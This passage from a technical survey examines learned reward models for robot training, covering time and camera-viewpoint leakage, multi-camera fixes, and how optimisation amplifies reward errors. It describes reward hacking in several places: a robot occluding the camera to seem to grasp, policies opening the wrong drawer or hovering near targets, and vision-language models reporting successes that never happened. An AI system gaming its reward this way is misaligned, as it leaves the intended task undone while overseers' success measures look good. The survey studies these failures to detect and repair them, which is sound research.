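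However, the difference between the two correlations was often small, with a median of no more than 0.05 for every evaluator. A correlation with time also does not show that a model counts frames, because it could be responding to the robot's motion. The individual suites are stronger evidence that models give credit for things that look like progress.

Final scores were more reliable. Of the top 10% of attempts by RoboReward's final score, 93% were complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. A model can therefore be good at filtering attempts after they end even if it is bad at rewarding a robot during them.

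### Training on stalls and setbacks

Editing the training videos can discourage a model from using elapsed time to estimate progress. World Value Models, a 2026 method, keeps some sections of a video as they are, repeats frames in others and plays others backwards. For example, if an edited clip runs to the middle of a demonstration, freezes for 20 frames and then rewinds to the quarter mark, the progress labels rise to 0.5, stay there and fall to 0.25. A model that only counts frames gets these labels wrong because the count keeps rising.

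Reversed and frozen clips don't look much like real failures. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, whereas a reversed video of a successful lift shows a gripper carefully lowering the cup. A stuck robot may keep moving its arm, but a frozen clip shows no movement. Robometer's training includes reversed clips, yet it recognised only 26% of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K. Without a version of Robometer trained on the same data minus those clips, it's impossible to say how much they helped.

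Real setbacks avoid this problem, but like other failures they have no exact progress labels. When a robot drops a cup on the way to a shelf, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, only require the score after the drop to be lower than the scores before the drop and after the robot has picked the cup up again. For a frame t during the setback, the loss is

[p_t − min(p_before, p_after) + m]₊²,

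where p is the predicted progress, m is a margin, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. If both reference scores are 0.6 and the margin is 0.1, a score of 0.65 after the drop costs 0.0225, while any score of 0.5 or less costs nothing. Successful videos without such events keep their time labels.

In a controlled test on four simulated tasks, the average success rate over training was 36.7% with these comparisons and 19.6% with time labels alone. Labeling only which of two attempts was better gave 19.4%. Using the same mixture of videos without the new loss gave 19.1%, so the extra videos alone don't explain the gain.

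The time labels were still useful. A model that continued training on the comparisons alone satisfied more of them, but its scores within an attempt spanned only about 0.002 on average, which gives a robot almost nothing to learn from. With training on both the time labels and the comparisons, the average range was about 0.51.

Nie and colleagues also trained real Franka arms for 30 minutes on each of six tasks. On three insertion tasks, the average success rate was 60.0% with their reward and 37.8% with Robometer's. The two models differ in more than their use of setbacks, so the simulated comparison is better evidence for this repair. In both settings, the robot also received the environment's reward for completing the task. The experiments don't test whether the learned reward transfers to a new body.

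### Hiding the order of the frames

Another approach is to make a frame's position in the video harder to infer. GVL shuffles the frames and asks a general-purpose vision-language model, without further training, to estimate how complete the task is in each. It tells the model only which frame came first, and that progress there is zero.

RRM-Bench-1K compares GVL, which shuffles the frames, with showing the frames in their original order, using Gemini 3.8 Flash for both. GVL found 42% of the falls, while the ordered sequence found 20%. But only 17% of the falls that GVL predicted were real, compared with 69% for the ordered sequence, and its F1 for falling was lower, at 0.240 against 0.305. The instructions given to the model also differed, so shuffling may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that shuffling has a drawback, since the order of frames also helps a model understand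 what happened.

ReWiND, a 2025 reward model, keeps the frames in order but gives only the first frame a position code, a signal that marks a frame's place in the sequence. The model can recognise the start, but no code distinguishes frame 30 from frame 60. ReWiND also trains on rewound videos.

An experiment on robot policies shows why removing position codes may not be enough. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied policies that remember earlier images. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up and place a cube a set number of times, up to five, and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames, sampled evenly over the episode and stamped with the time. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

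When the robot was made to stand still twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes, almost always because the robot pressed the button too soon. Success fell just as much when the robot rolled its wrist back and forth instead of standing still. When the robot paused but the pause was kept out of its memory, success returned to almost its original level. The failures therefore came from what the policy remembered, rather than from the pause disrupting the movement.

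Changing the time stamps without changing the images had a similar effect. When the clock ran 1.5 times as fast, success fell to 18 out of 50, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When the clock ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. These results are direct evidence that the policy used time to judge progress.

Zhang and An then trained a policy without time stamps. Changes to the clock did not affect it, but the two pauses still cut its success to 21 out of 50. Frames from the pauses filled slots in its memory, and the policy apparently treated them as progress on the task. A reward model without position codes could make a similar error if it can still infer how many frames it has received.

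Retraining on demonstrations with added pauses didn't solve the problem either. On the cube task, pauses no longer lowered the policy's success, but only because it had become worse at counting without them. A better fix was to replace any stretch in which the robot and the scene returned to an earlier state with a single frame. This recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining, but it sometimes collapsed a real repetition as if nothing had happened. It also relied on information from the simulator, such as the force on the arm, that would be harder to get on a real robot.

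These experiments concern policies, but the same test would work on a frozen reward model. A researcher could insert five seconds of standing still into a video and compare the final image's score with and without the pause. The task state is identical, so any difference in score is leakage. Playing the video at half speed would test the effect of pace. The test should also include a robot that fidgets without affecting the task, because a model may learn to ignore still frames but count moving ones as progress.

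## Camera placement and what the camera can see

The target robot usually has a different camera from the ones that shot the reward model's training videos. A person may have filmed those from head height, while the robot's camera stands on a tripod across the table or is mounted on its wrist. A tripod camera's position is a fixed cue, like the gripper's colour, but the policy can still change what the camera sees by putting the arm in front of the object or lining the gripper up with the lens. It can also turn a wrist camera away from the work.

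Lining up with the lens works because a single camera records directions, not distances. In the simplest model of a camera, a point x metres to the side and z metres away appears at the image position

u = f · x / z,

where f is a constant of the lens. Suppose a target is 10 cm to the side and 1 m away, and the gripper is 12 cm to the side and 1.2 m away. Both appear at 0.1f, so the gripper seems to touch a target that is really 20 cm from it. The image still holds some clues, since the gripper looks a sixth smaller than it would beside the target, but a reward model may not use them. A camera at the side of the table would show the gap clearly.

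The same arrangement of gripper and target can score high from one camera and low from another, which is leakage. Although the policy can't move the camera, it can find arrangements that make the task look finished from the camera's position.

### Scoring one execution from several angles

The direct way to measure this leakage is to keep the execution the same and change only the camera. Li and colleagues ran this test on their reward model, DiTaR, and on ReWiND, the progress model that trains on rewound videos. In simulated tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, they turned the camera's view sideways (yaw) and measured how much each model's reward changed relative to its reward for the original video.

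| Camera yaw | 4° | 8° | 16° | 24° | 32° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's change divided by DiTaR's | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Videos in which DiTaR changed less | 82% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

When they scored the same attempts from a second simulated camera, ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5% and DiTaR's by 3.2%.

DiTaR's reward is less steady in some settings than these ratios suggest. On Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, turning the camera by 8° changed DiTaR's reward by 28.3% and ReWiND's by 55.0%. On real videos, the same turn changed them by 4.3% and 30.0%. Someone who bumps into a tripod could easily turn the camera that far.

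DiTaR gets its stability partly from the way it compresses video. A decoder has to reconstruct the later part of a five-frame clip from the earlier part and some extra information. In the first stage of training, that information is the task instruction and a small code, z_irr. The instruction already conveys the task, so the code is most useful if it records everything else. In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze these networks, take the instruction away and train a second encoder to fill the gap with a new code, z_rel:

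- Stage 1: later part = earlier part + D(earlier part, z_irr, instruction)
- Stage 2: later part = earlier part + D(earlier part, z_irr, z_rel)

An instruction such as "push the red T-shaped block into place" doesn't mention the camera, so a code that stands in for it has little need to include information about the camera either. The decoder, D, also receives the earlier part of the clip directly, so neither code needs to record the position of a stationary camera.

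The reward is based on how much the match between z_rel and a prediction improves. The camera angle can still affect it in two ways. The second encoder lowers its error by passing on anything that helps the decoder, which can include information about the view because the loss doesn't penalize it. The network that makes the prediction also receives the full preceding frames, which show the scene from that camera angle.

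Li and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and trained the two models on different data. They retrained ReWiND only on videos of the benchmark tasks. DiTaR learned mostly from three large collections of real robot videos, filmed by cameras on the robots' heads and around the workspace, and only 5% of its data came from the two simulators. Some of DiTaR's advantage may come from this more varied data rather than from its two-stage training. Training both models on the same videos would separate the two explanations.

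A reward can also change a lot without ranking states differently. When Li and colleagues zoomed in on a Meta-World video by a factor of 1.25, ReWiND's average reward changed by 42.2% and DiTaR's by 1.4%. ReWiND's reward was lower throughout the video but still rose as it went on. A drop like that would do the most harm to a success detector with a fixed threshold.

Policies trained with DiTaR's reward reached a final success rate of 94.3% on Meta-World, compared with 65.2% for those trained with ReWiND's. But the experiment didn't vary the camera, and the simulator also supplied a success reward, so the result doesn't show that the reward's steadiness under camera changes caused the improvement.

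### Giving the reward model the camera's position

AnyviewMeter, the method by Tu and colleagues, doesn't try to remove the camera from the features. It tells the reward model where the camera is. If someone has calibrated the camera, software can work out the line in space along which each patch of the image looks. Six numbers describe that line, three for its direction d and three for its moment

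m = c × d,

where c is the camera's position and × is the cross product of two vectors.

For a camera 1 m above the origin that looks along the x-axis, d = (1, 0, 0) and m = (0, 1, 0). Raising the camera to 2 m changes m to (0, 2, 0). Moving it forwards along its line of sight changes neither d nor m, because the six numbers describe the line and not a point on it. The model can get the camera's viewing direction from these numbers, but not how far away anything is or whether something blocks the camera's view.

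Tu and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer with and without these rays on the simulated cube-picking task and tested both versions from 17 camera positions. They measured the average gap between predicted progress and true progress from the simulator, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one camera, the rays lowered this error from 0.099–0.117 to 0.078–0.092, depending on the group of cameras. For cameras with a narrower field of view, the error fell by 21%.

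The rays reduced leakage less than these errors might suggest. The average variation between cameras for the same state fell only from 0.041–0.057 to 0.034–0.048. The rays also lowered the error less for cameras outside the training range (about 14%) than for cameras within it (27%), so they seem to help the model interpret images in general more than they help it cope with a new position.

A second camera can show what the first one misses, but averaging the two cameras' scores works poorly. With the original Robometer, scores from the best single camera on the cube-picking task had a correlation of 0.788 with progress. Averaging them with scores from the worst camera lowered the correlation to 0.434. AnyviewMeter instead processes the images from both cameras together. Its representation of each image can draw on the other camera's image from the same moment and on earlier images, but not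 on later ones. If the arm blocks one camera's view of a stack of cubes, the model can use the other camera's view when it computes a score.

The table gives the error for the cameras furthest outside the training range. The first two columns of figures are for Robometer fine-tuned on images alone.

| Simulated task | One camera | Two cameras, scores averaged | AnyviewMeter with two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
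| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Across all camera groups, AnyviewMeter's error was 41% to 69% lower than the error from averaging. One of the two cameras was always in the same standard position, so the model never received two unfamiliar views at once.

Most of the gain came from letting information flow both ways between the two cameras' images, rather than from adding the rays. On the cube-picking task, the error was 0.049 without rays when information flowed only from the first camera's image to the second's. Letting information flow both ways lowered the error to 0.037, although that version also trained for longer. Adding the rays lowered the error to 0.034.

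Tu and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Across three tasks with cups, its average error was 0.081, about 21% lower than the 0.103 for averaged scores. The recordings were all demonstrations, with no failed attempts, and their progress labels came from elapsed time.

The wrist camera complicates this result. It is attached to the arm, so the rays that describe its position also reveal the arm's pose. In successful demonstrations, the wrist tends to be in a similar place at each stage of the task, so a model could estimate progress from the pose alone, without any information about the cups. Tu and colleagues reversed and froze some training clips to prevent the model from relying on frame counts. But the arm's pose still corresponds to the labels in those clips, so the model can still use it. Checking for this would require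 moving the arm along the demonstrated path with no cup in the scene and seeing whether the predicted progress still rises.

The method needs a calibrated camera and a separate fine-tuned model for each task. Tu and colleagues trained each version only once, and they haven't tested how calibration errors affect the score. They also scored only recordings. A wrist camera that follows a demonstrator's movements usually points at the work, but a policy in training could learn to point it wherever the score is highest.

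### Separating the scene from the view

Many rewards use CLIP, a network that turns images and sentences into embeddings that can be compared. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the current image and the instruction. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mapped the CLIP embeddings of images of five Meta-World tasks from three cameras. Images from the same camera clustered together, even when they showed different tasks. The map shows that the embeddings contain a lot of information about the camera, but it doesn't show how much the reward depends on that information.

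Their repair uses one encoder for the scene and another for the view, trained on 500 images from several cameras. The training takes an image of scene 1 from camera 1 and an image of scene 2 from camera 2, and asks a decoder to produce scene 1 as camera 2 would show it:

image of scene 1 from camera 2 ≈ D(scene code of image 1, view code of image 2).

A scene code that still contained camera 1's angle would conflict with the view code, so training favors a scene code that keeps the contents of the scene and drops the angle. After training, Zhou and colleagues discard the view encoder and compute the reward from the scene code. Because the robot is part of the scene, the scene code keeps the arm's pose by design, and the procedure corrects for differences in the camera but not in the body.

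Zhou and colleagues then trained policies to press a button and open a drawer, with the reward computed from one of three camera positions. All the policies reached high success rates, with small differences early in training. They received the simulator's state instead of images, so moving the camera could affect the results only through the reward.

This is still a mild test, because the policies also received a reward from the simulator when they succeeded, and the paper gives the results only as learning curves. The learned reward can also score the same state differently from each of the three cameras and still lead to the same final success. In a separate experiment, policies did worse without the scene-and-view training, which suggests that the training helps, but that experiment didn't test the three cameras.

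After fine-tuning the encoder on images of a Sawyer arm, Zhou and colleagues also used the reward to train a different robot, a Franka Panda arm, in another simulator, Panda-Gym. Success stayed high without further fine-tuning but dropped sharply with the original CLIP encoder. The arm, its movements and the style of the images all changed, so the result doesn't show which of these the fine-tuning helped with.

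The yaw tests of DiTaR and the main tests of AnyviewMeter changed only the camera, so they isolate its effect more cleanly, but they provide no evidence that either reward would work on an unfamiliar arm. A new robot often comes with a new camera position, and a reward that handles the new position could still fail because of the gripper.

### Policies that use the blind spot

The best-known case of a robot exploiting its camera comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In its method, a person watches two short clips of a simulated agent and chooses the one that comes closer to achieving the goal. A reward model learns from these choices, and a policy trains on the model's rewards. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

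A more accurate reward model wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have reproduced the judges' mistake more faithfully. OpenAI addressed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth. The account gives no figures for how often the robot did this or how well the lines worked. The case shows that a policy can exploit a viewpoint, but it doesn't involve transfer between bodies, because the robot's body was the same throughout.

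In 2025, students at Stanford University found a similar failure when the reward came from Gemma-3, an open vision-language model from Google. The model computed the reward from images of FetchReach, a simulated task in which an arm has to bring its gripper to a red target.

Before training a policy, the students compared the model's rewards with how close the gripper actually was to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the image. It was −0.2 when one was behind the other as seen from the camera, so the reward contained useful information about sideways distance but almost none about depth.

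In tests of the trained policy with 100 random targets, the arm reached the target in only 7% of attempts, but more than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. The policy had learned to correct the gripper's position across the image, which raised the reward, but not along the line of sight, where the reward provided almost no information.

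The students report that the failed attempts earned high rewards, which points to exploitation. A signal-limited failure could look similar, because a reward that doesn't change with depth would also leave the gripper somewhere in the corridor. The two can occur together, since a policy may collect a false reward and then have no signal to lead it away.

To fix this, the students scored half of the parallel simulations from the front and half from the side. The corridor disappeared, success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target (success required 0.05). This suggests that the original viewpoint is a likely cause of the corridor. But more than half of the attempts still failed, and this was a small course project on one task with few training runs.

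Mixing the views helps because each camera has its own corridor of positions where the gripper appears to touch the target, and two cameras' corridors cross only near the target. Suppose the gripper scores 0.9 when it appears to touch the target and 0.2 when it clearly doesn't. If each camera is used half the time, a gripper in the front camera's corridor but far from the target averages 0.55, while one touching the target averages 0.9.

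The calculation assumes that the policy has no information about which camera will score it. A policy that receives the scoring camera's image could learn to use the front corridor when the image shows the front view and the side corridor when it shows the side view. Scoring every attempt from both cameras and taking the lower score would prevent this, but it would also reject real successes whenever either view is poor.

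### What more cameras can fix

A humanoid robot hides parts of its own body from almost any camera. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by learning from four cameras placed at 90° intervals around the robot. Periodically during training, the method films an attempt from one of these cameras, chosen at random. A pretrained video model then scores how well the footage matches a description such as "a humanoid robot sitting on a chair".

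The method doesn't pay these scores to the robot directly. It trains a network f to assign a value to each state of the simulator, so that comparisons between attempts agree with comparisons between their films:

σ(average f in attempt A − average f in attempt B) ≈ σ(ψ_A − ψ_B).

Here ψ is the film's score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the front camera adds 0.1 to every score, it will favor attempt A in some comparisons and attempt B in others, so this bias should largely average out when cameras are chosen at random. A second loss trains f to represent two attempts similarly when their films look similar, which lets the method learn more from each camera.

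During training, the robot's reward depends on f and the simulator's state, not on an image, so the camera's position can't change the reward for a given state and the robot gains nothing by blocking the lens. Errors can still enter earlier, through the films used to train f. The approach also needs a full description of the state. A real robot can measure its own joint angles, but it often needs a camera to find the chair.

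Luo and colleagues compared choosing randomly among the four cameras with using each camera alone. The table gives the average score, out of 1,000, over three training runs for three of the tasks.

| Camera | Running | Walking over slopes | Sitting on a movable chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 611 | 560 | 528 |
| 90° | 651 | 639 | 659 |
| 180° | 875 | 647 | 452 |
| 270° | 568 | 658 | 724 |
| Random choice of the four | 749 | 735 | 757 |

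The two side views worked best for sitting, probably because they show the distance between the robot and the chair. On a fourth task, standing still, all the cameras worked about equally well.

Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four raised the scores on these tasks by 98, 96 and 98 points, which matches the difference from the 90° camera. Compared with the best single camera for each task, the random choice gained 77 points on slopes and 33 on sitting, but lost 126 on running. Scores also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 143 points on slopes and 109 on sitting. The clearest benefit of several cameras is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which is best.

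All of these policies also received the benchmark's own task reward, and the robot didn't change. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a policy trained on the learned reward alone would exploit it even with all four cameras.

More cameras help only if at least one of them shows the outcome. Four cameras around a closed box can't show whether the toy is inside, and a gripper that closes completely around a small object hides it from every side. The scores from the four cameras may still agree closely, because they all rest on the same indirect evidence, such as the movement of the arm. Tu and colleagues make the same point about earlier work on combining views, where agreement between views doesn't establish that either one contains the evidence needed. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, most general-purpose models reported progress from pairs of images that showed no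 evidence of the task.

A designer can sometimes make the outcome observable by requiring the robot to open its gripper and back away before the reward model scores the attempt, or by adding a force sensor that registers whether the gripper is holding anything. Otherwise, the designer has to choose what reward to give when the camera can't see the outcome. If a progress reward keeps its last value when the object disappears from view, a robot that has reached 0.6 can keep collecting 0.6 by hiding the object, even after dropping it. If the reward falls to zero instead, the robot loses reward whenever it moves the object out of view, even when the task is to put the object in a cupboard.

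## When training raises the reward without completing the task

A robot that drops an object and then hides it to keep its reward is using a leaked cue. Whether training makes this behaviour more common depends on how much reward it earns compared with the robot's other attempts, and on how often the robot already does it.

### How training reweights behaviour

A common way to improve an existing policy is to reward high scores while charging for changes to the starting behaviour. Training then maximises

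E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy and E_π[r] is the new policy's average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the mix of attempts has moved from the starting mix, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β is the price of each unit of change, so a small β allows strong optimisation.

The best solution has a closed form:

p(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) · exp(r/β).

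Here p₀(outcome) is the share of attempts that had this outcome before training, p(outcome) is the share afterwards, and r is the outcome's reward. The symbol ∝ means the shares still need scaling to add up to 100%.

A hypothetical reward might give 0.04 to an idle robot, 0.36 to one that only copies the demonstrator's final pose, and 0.68 to one that completes the task in a new pose.

| Outcome | Reward | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
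|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.04 | 89% | 54.6% | under 0.1% |
| Copies the pose only | 0.36 | 10% | 30.4% | 1.6% |
| Succeeds | 0.68 | 1% | 15.0% | 98.3% |

At β = 0.2, twice as many attempts end in mimicry as in success, even though success is fifteen times as common as before. A graph of the success rate would show the improvement but not the mimicry. With stronger optimisation, success becomes more common than mimicry.

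As β falls, an outcome becomes more common as long as its reward is above the policy's current average reward. That average starts at 0.08, so mimicry grows at first. It peaks at about 35% of attempts when β is 0.14 and the average reward has reached 0.36. Lowering β further replaces mimicry with success.

Suppose instead that the robot's body is new and it can't yet do the task, so the starting shares are 90%, 10% and 0%. Mimicry rises to 35.5% at β = 0.2 and to 98.5% at β = 0.05. Stronger optimisation makes the result worse because it multiplies the starting shares, which leaves success at 0% while mimicry grows. The reward is the same in both cases and ranks success highest, but training on it reinforces the wrong behaviour while the robot can't succeed.

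A robot that is able to succeed may still never do so during training. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row, and an algorithm can't reinforce a success that hasn't happened. However, real training can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which the formula doesn't describe. A robot that mostly mimics can still learn the task if it keeps exploring and happens to succeed, because success raises its reward from 0.36 to 0.68.

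The formula also implies that training amplifies a leaked cue only if the cue varies across the robot's own attempts and if attempts with that cue score above average. The arm's pose can meet both conditions, but the gripper's colour alone can't, because it is the same in every attempt. If an unfamiliar gripper subtracts 0.3 from every score, it multiplies every term by exp(−0.3/β), and the scaling to 100% cancels the change.

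Attempts with the same outcome often get different rewards. The formula then uses the average of exp(r/β) over those attempts, which the highest scores dominate under strong optimisation. Suppose one kind of failure always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Their average rewards are equal, but at β = 0.05 the formula multiplies the second kind's share by a factor about 200 times larger than the first's.

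### More open drawers, including the wrong one

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm further out and didn't complete the task. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

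Robometer used eight frames of video to estimate the probability that the task was complete, and the researchers trained this policy on that estimate. For comparison, they trained the same policy in the same way on the true state of the middle drawer, which the simulator supplied. Each training run took 5,040 attempts. They then used the simulator to score every trained policy on 512 fixed starting situations.

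| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five main training runs with Robometer. Only the reward differed between the first and last rows, so the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was working.

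Robometer's own recipe for online training had the same problem. It penalizes the robot for each step, rewards it for predicted progress, and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In recordings from a related experiment on the drawer task, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, but only 73% of successes did. Training policies with the recipe raised their success rate by 5.7 points and their rate of wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

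The failure also occurred when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures. The size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, but its direction matches the simulation.

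Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, had already reported this kind of failure in its competitor, RoboReward. In their experiment with a bowl, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes too soon and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, which should discourage such errors. But the video and instruction in those pairs come from different tasks, while a robot that opens the wrong drawer does almost everything the right task requires. Luo and colleagues recommend also training on failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

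### The accuracy score that hid the failure

Before training, Robometer seemed to score the starting policy's attempts accurately, with an AUROC of .850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was .539, barely better than guessing.

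Both figures can be true because wrong-object failures were a minority. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in some other way, usually without making much progress. Robometer separated successes from this larger group well, with an AUROC of .914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

This is another way a reward can pass a ranking test and still train a bad policy, as happened when XIRL learned from mixed-quality videos.

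Successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61, both far above the .32 average for all attempts. Training therefore made both more common, at the expense of the other failures. Robometer didn't have to score the wrong drawer higher than the right one for this to happen.

A second study followed individual starting situations before and after training, this time from a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in ways other than opening the wrong drawer became successes, while 189 such attempts changed to opening the wrong drawer. Only 45 went from success to the wrong drawer. Most of the damage therefore came from failures that training could have turned into successes but didn't, rather than from a loss of existing skill.

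Stronger optimisation corrects such a reward in the toy calculation, but it doesn't always do so. It favours whichever outcome has the highest scores, and in the second study the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts. In a simpler form of training, the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each leading to different movements. As one algorithm concentrated on the patterns with the highest scores, wrong-object failures came to dominate and the success rate fell in both runs.

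### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second simulated task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each position it favoured led to either the right stack or the wrong one. The prediction therefore depended on whether wrong stacks scored higher than right ones, not on whether they scored higher than the average attempt.

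When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that was the target or the decoy. The researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make wrong stacks more common if the near-red decoy was in the second position. With the decoy there, wrong stacks scored .67 on average and right stacks .55. Training on these scores raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them.

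They predicted no amplification when the cubes swapped places, or when the target stayed in the first position but training mixed near-red and blue decoys. In both cases, training on Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero, and success rates reached 88% and 84%. A reward model can therefore be safe or exploitable for the same task, depending on where each cube lies.

The formula also did well with the 24 noise patterns, where it applies more directly. The predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89 across 26 results, each from a drawer run or a stacking run tested with one colour of decoy. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation for full policy training, because that training also creates new behaviour.

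To run the resulting check, someone runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores the attempts with the reward model, and looks for any kind of failure that scores above the attempts it could replace. This took only 120 to 512 attempts. The check was right in all nine studies of full training, although the researchers made two of the predictions only after training. On a real robot, a person would have to label the attempts from video. The check can find only kinds of failure that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

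### Removing the cue from the image

To stop the robot from earning reward by moving the wrong object, Luo and colleagues changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final scene, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting place, and rendered the images again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed the cabinet unchanged.

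Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same results as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where training had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, policies trained on this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward.

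A control experiment rendered the final scene again without putting anything back, and the wrong-object failures grew as before. So the repair worked by removing the cue rather than through a side effect of rendering. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful robots also nudged the other drawers.

The false reward in these experiments comes from moving the wrong object, and the same robot acts in every condition. So *CRITICHACK* is strong evidence for how optimisation amplifies an error in a reward, but it isn't evidence of embodiment leakage.

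A researcher could use the same method on a body cue. To test for mimicry, they would label the attempts in which the arm reached the demonstrator's pose without doing the task, and compare the scores of those attempts with the rest. To remove the cue, they could re-render each final scene with the arm in one standard pose. That would be awkward for tasks that end with an object in the gripper, and Luo and colleagues didn't try it.

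### When the robot starts from nothing

The drawer policy already succeeded in about one attempt in six. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which robots began with random movements and received reward only from a vision-language model. This is closer to the toy calculation with a success share of zero. Their model, also called SOLE-R1, writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video and then estimates progress. They compared it with other reward models on 40 tasks, most of them simulated.

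Policies trained with rewards from SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025. For each task, the researchers compared "perceived success", the highest progress the reward model predicted during an attempt, with the highest true reward the robot achieved, averaging both over the trained policy's attempts.

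A failure counted as reward hacking if perceived success was high but true success was low, and as signal-limited if both were low. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly by reward hacking, while most of SOLE-R1's failures were signal-limited. In those failures, the robot might hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly while predicted progress stayed low.

This comparison shows the gap between reward and success, but it is a rough test for exploitation. It uses the highest prediction in each attempt, so one brief error can make perceived success look high. It also measures policies only at the end of training, so it doesn't show how much training raised their perceived success. A reward model that often predicts success when the robot has failed might have given a random policy high scores too.

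The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each a main cause of error. The table shows three of the four models.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
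| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The third row includes credit for a gripper near a handle it hasn't pulled, or an object lined up with a container but not inside it. All the models made these errors about equally often, but SOLE-R1 usually stopped at a moderate score, while the general-purpose models often went on to report success. Schroeder and colleagues describe cases in which those models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp.

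SOLE-R1's training labels may account for some of its credit for proximity. For simulated videos, the label combines two distances:

y = (1 − w) × (gripper to object) + w × (object to goal),

where w is a weight chosen for each task. Progress rises as y falls, so unless w is 1, an arm that approaches an untouched object gets a higher label. Because the reward pays the level of progress at every step, a policy can keep collecting that credit without ever touching the object.

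Schroeder and colleagues simulated failures by inserting random actions into successful demonstrations. When they trained a version of the model without these failures, reward hacking increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near the target, line up their pose or hide the evidence of failure. This version's training data still included videos with reversed sections, so reversing successful videos wasn't an adequate substitute for the simulated failures.

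Removing the written explanations instead made the reward flatter and noisier, and more of the failures were signal-limited. Success rates fell for both versions, so they don't show a designer that the first needs better examples of failure and the second needs a clearer signal.

Schroeder and colleagues report that SOLE-R1's training did not include some of the robots in these tests, including a Sawyer and a Fetch. Several of these robots still learned successfully from its rewards, which is evidence that a reward can transfer. But the new robots came with new tasks, scenes and cameras, so the failures can't be traced to the body. The robots that lined up their pose may have been exploiting a body cue, but no experiment tested this by holding the task state fixed.

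### A success detector that answers too soon

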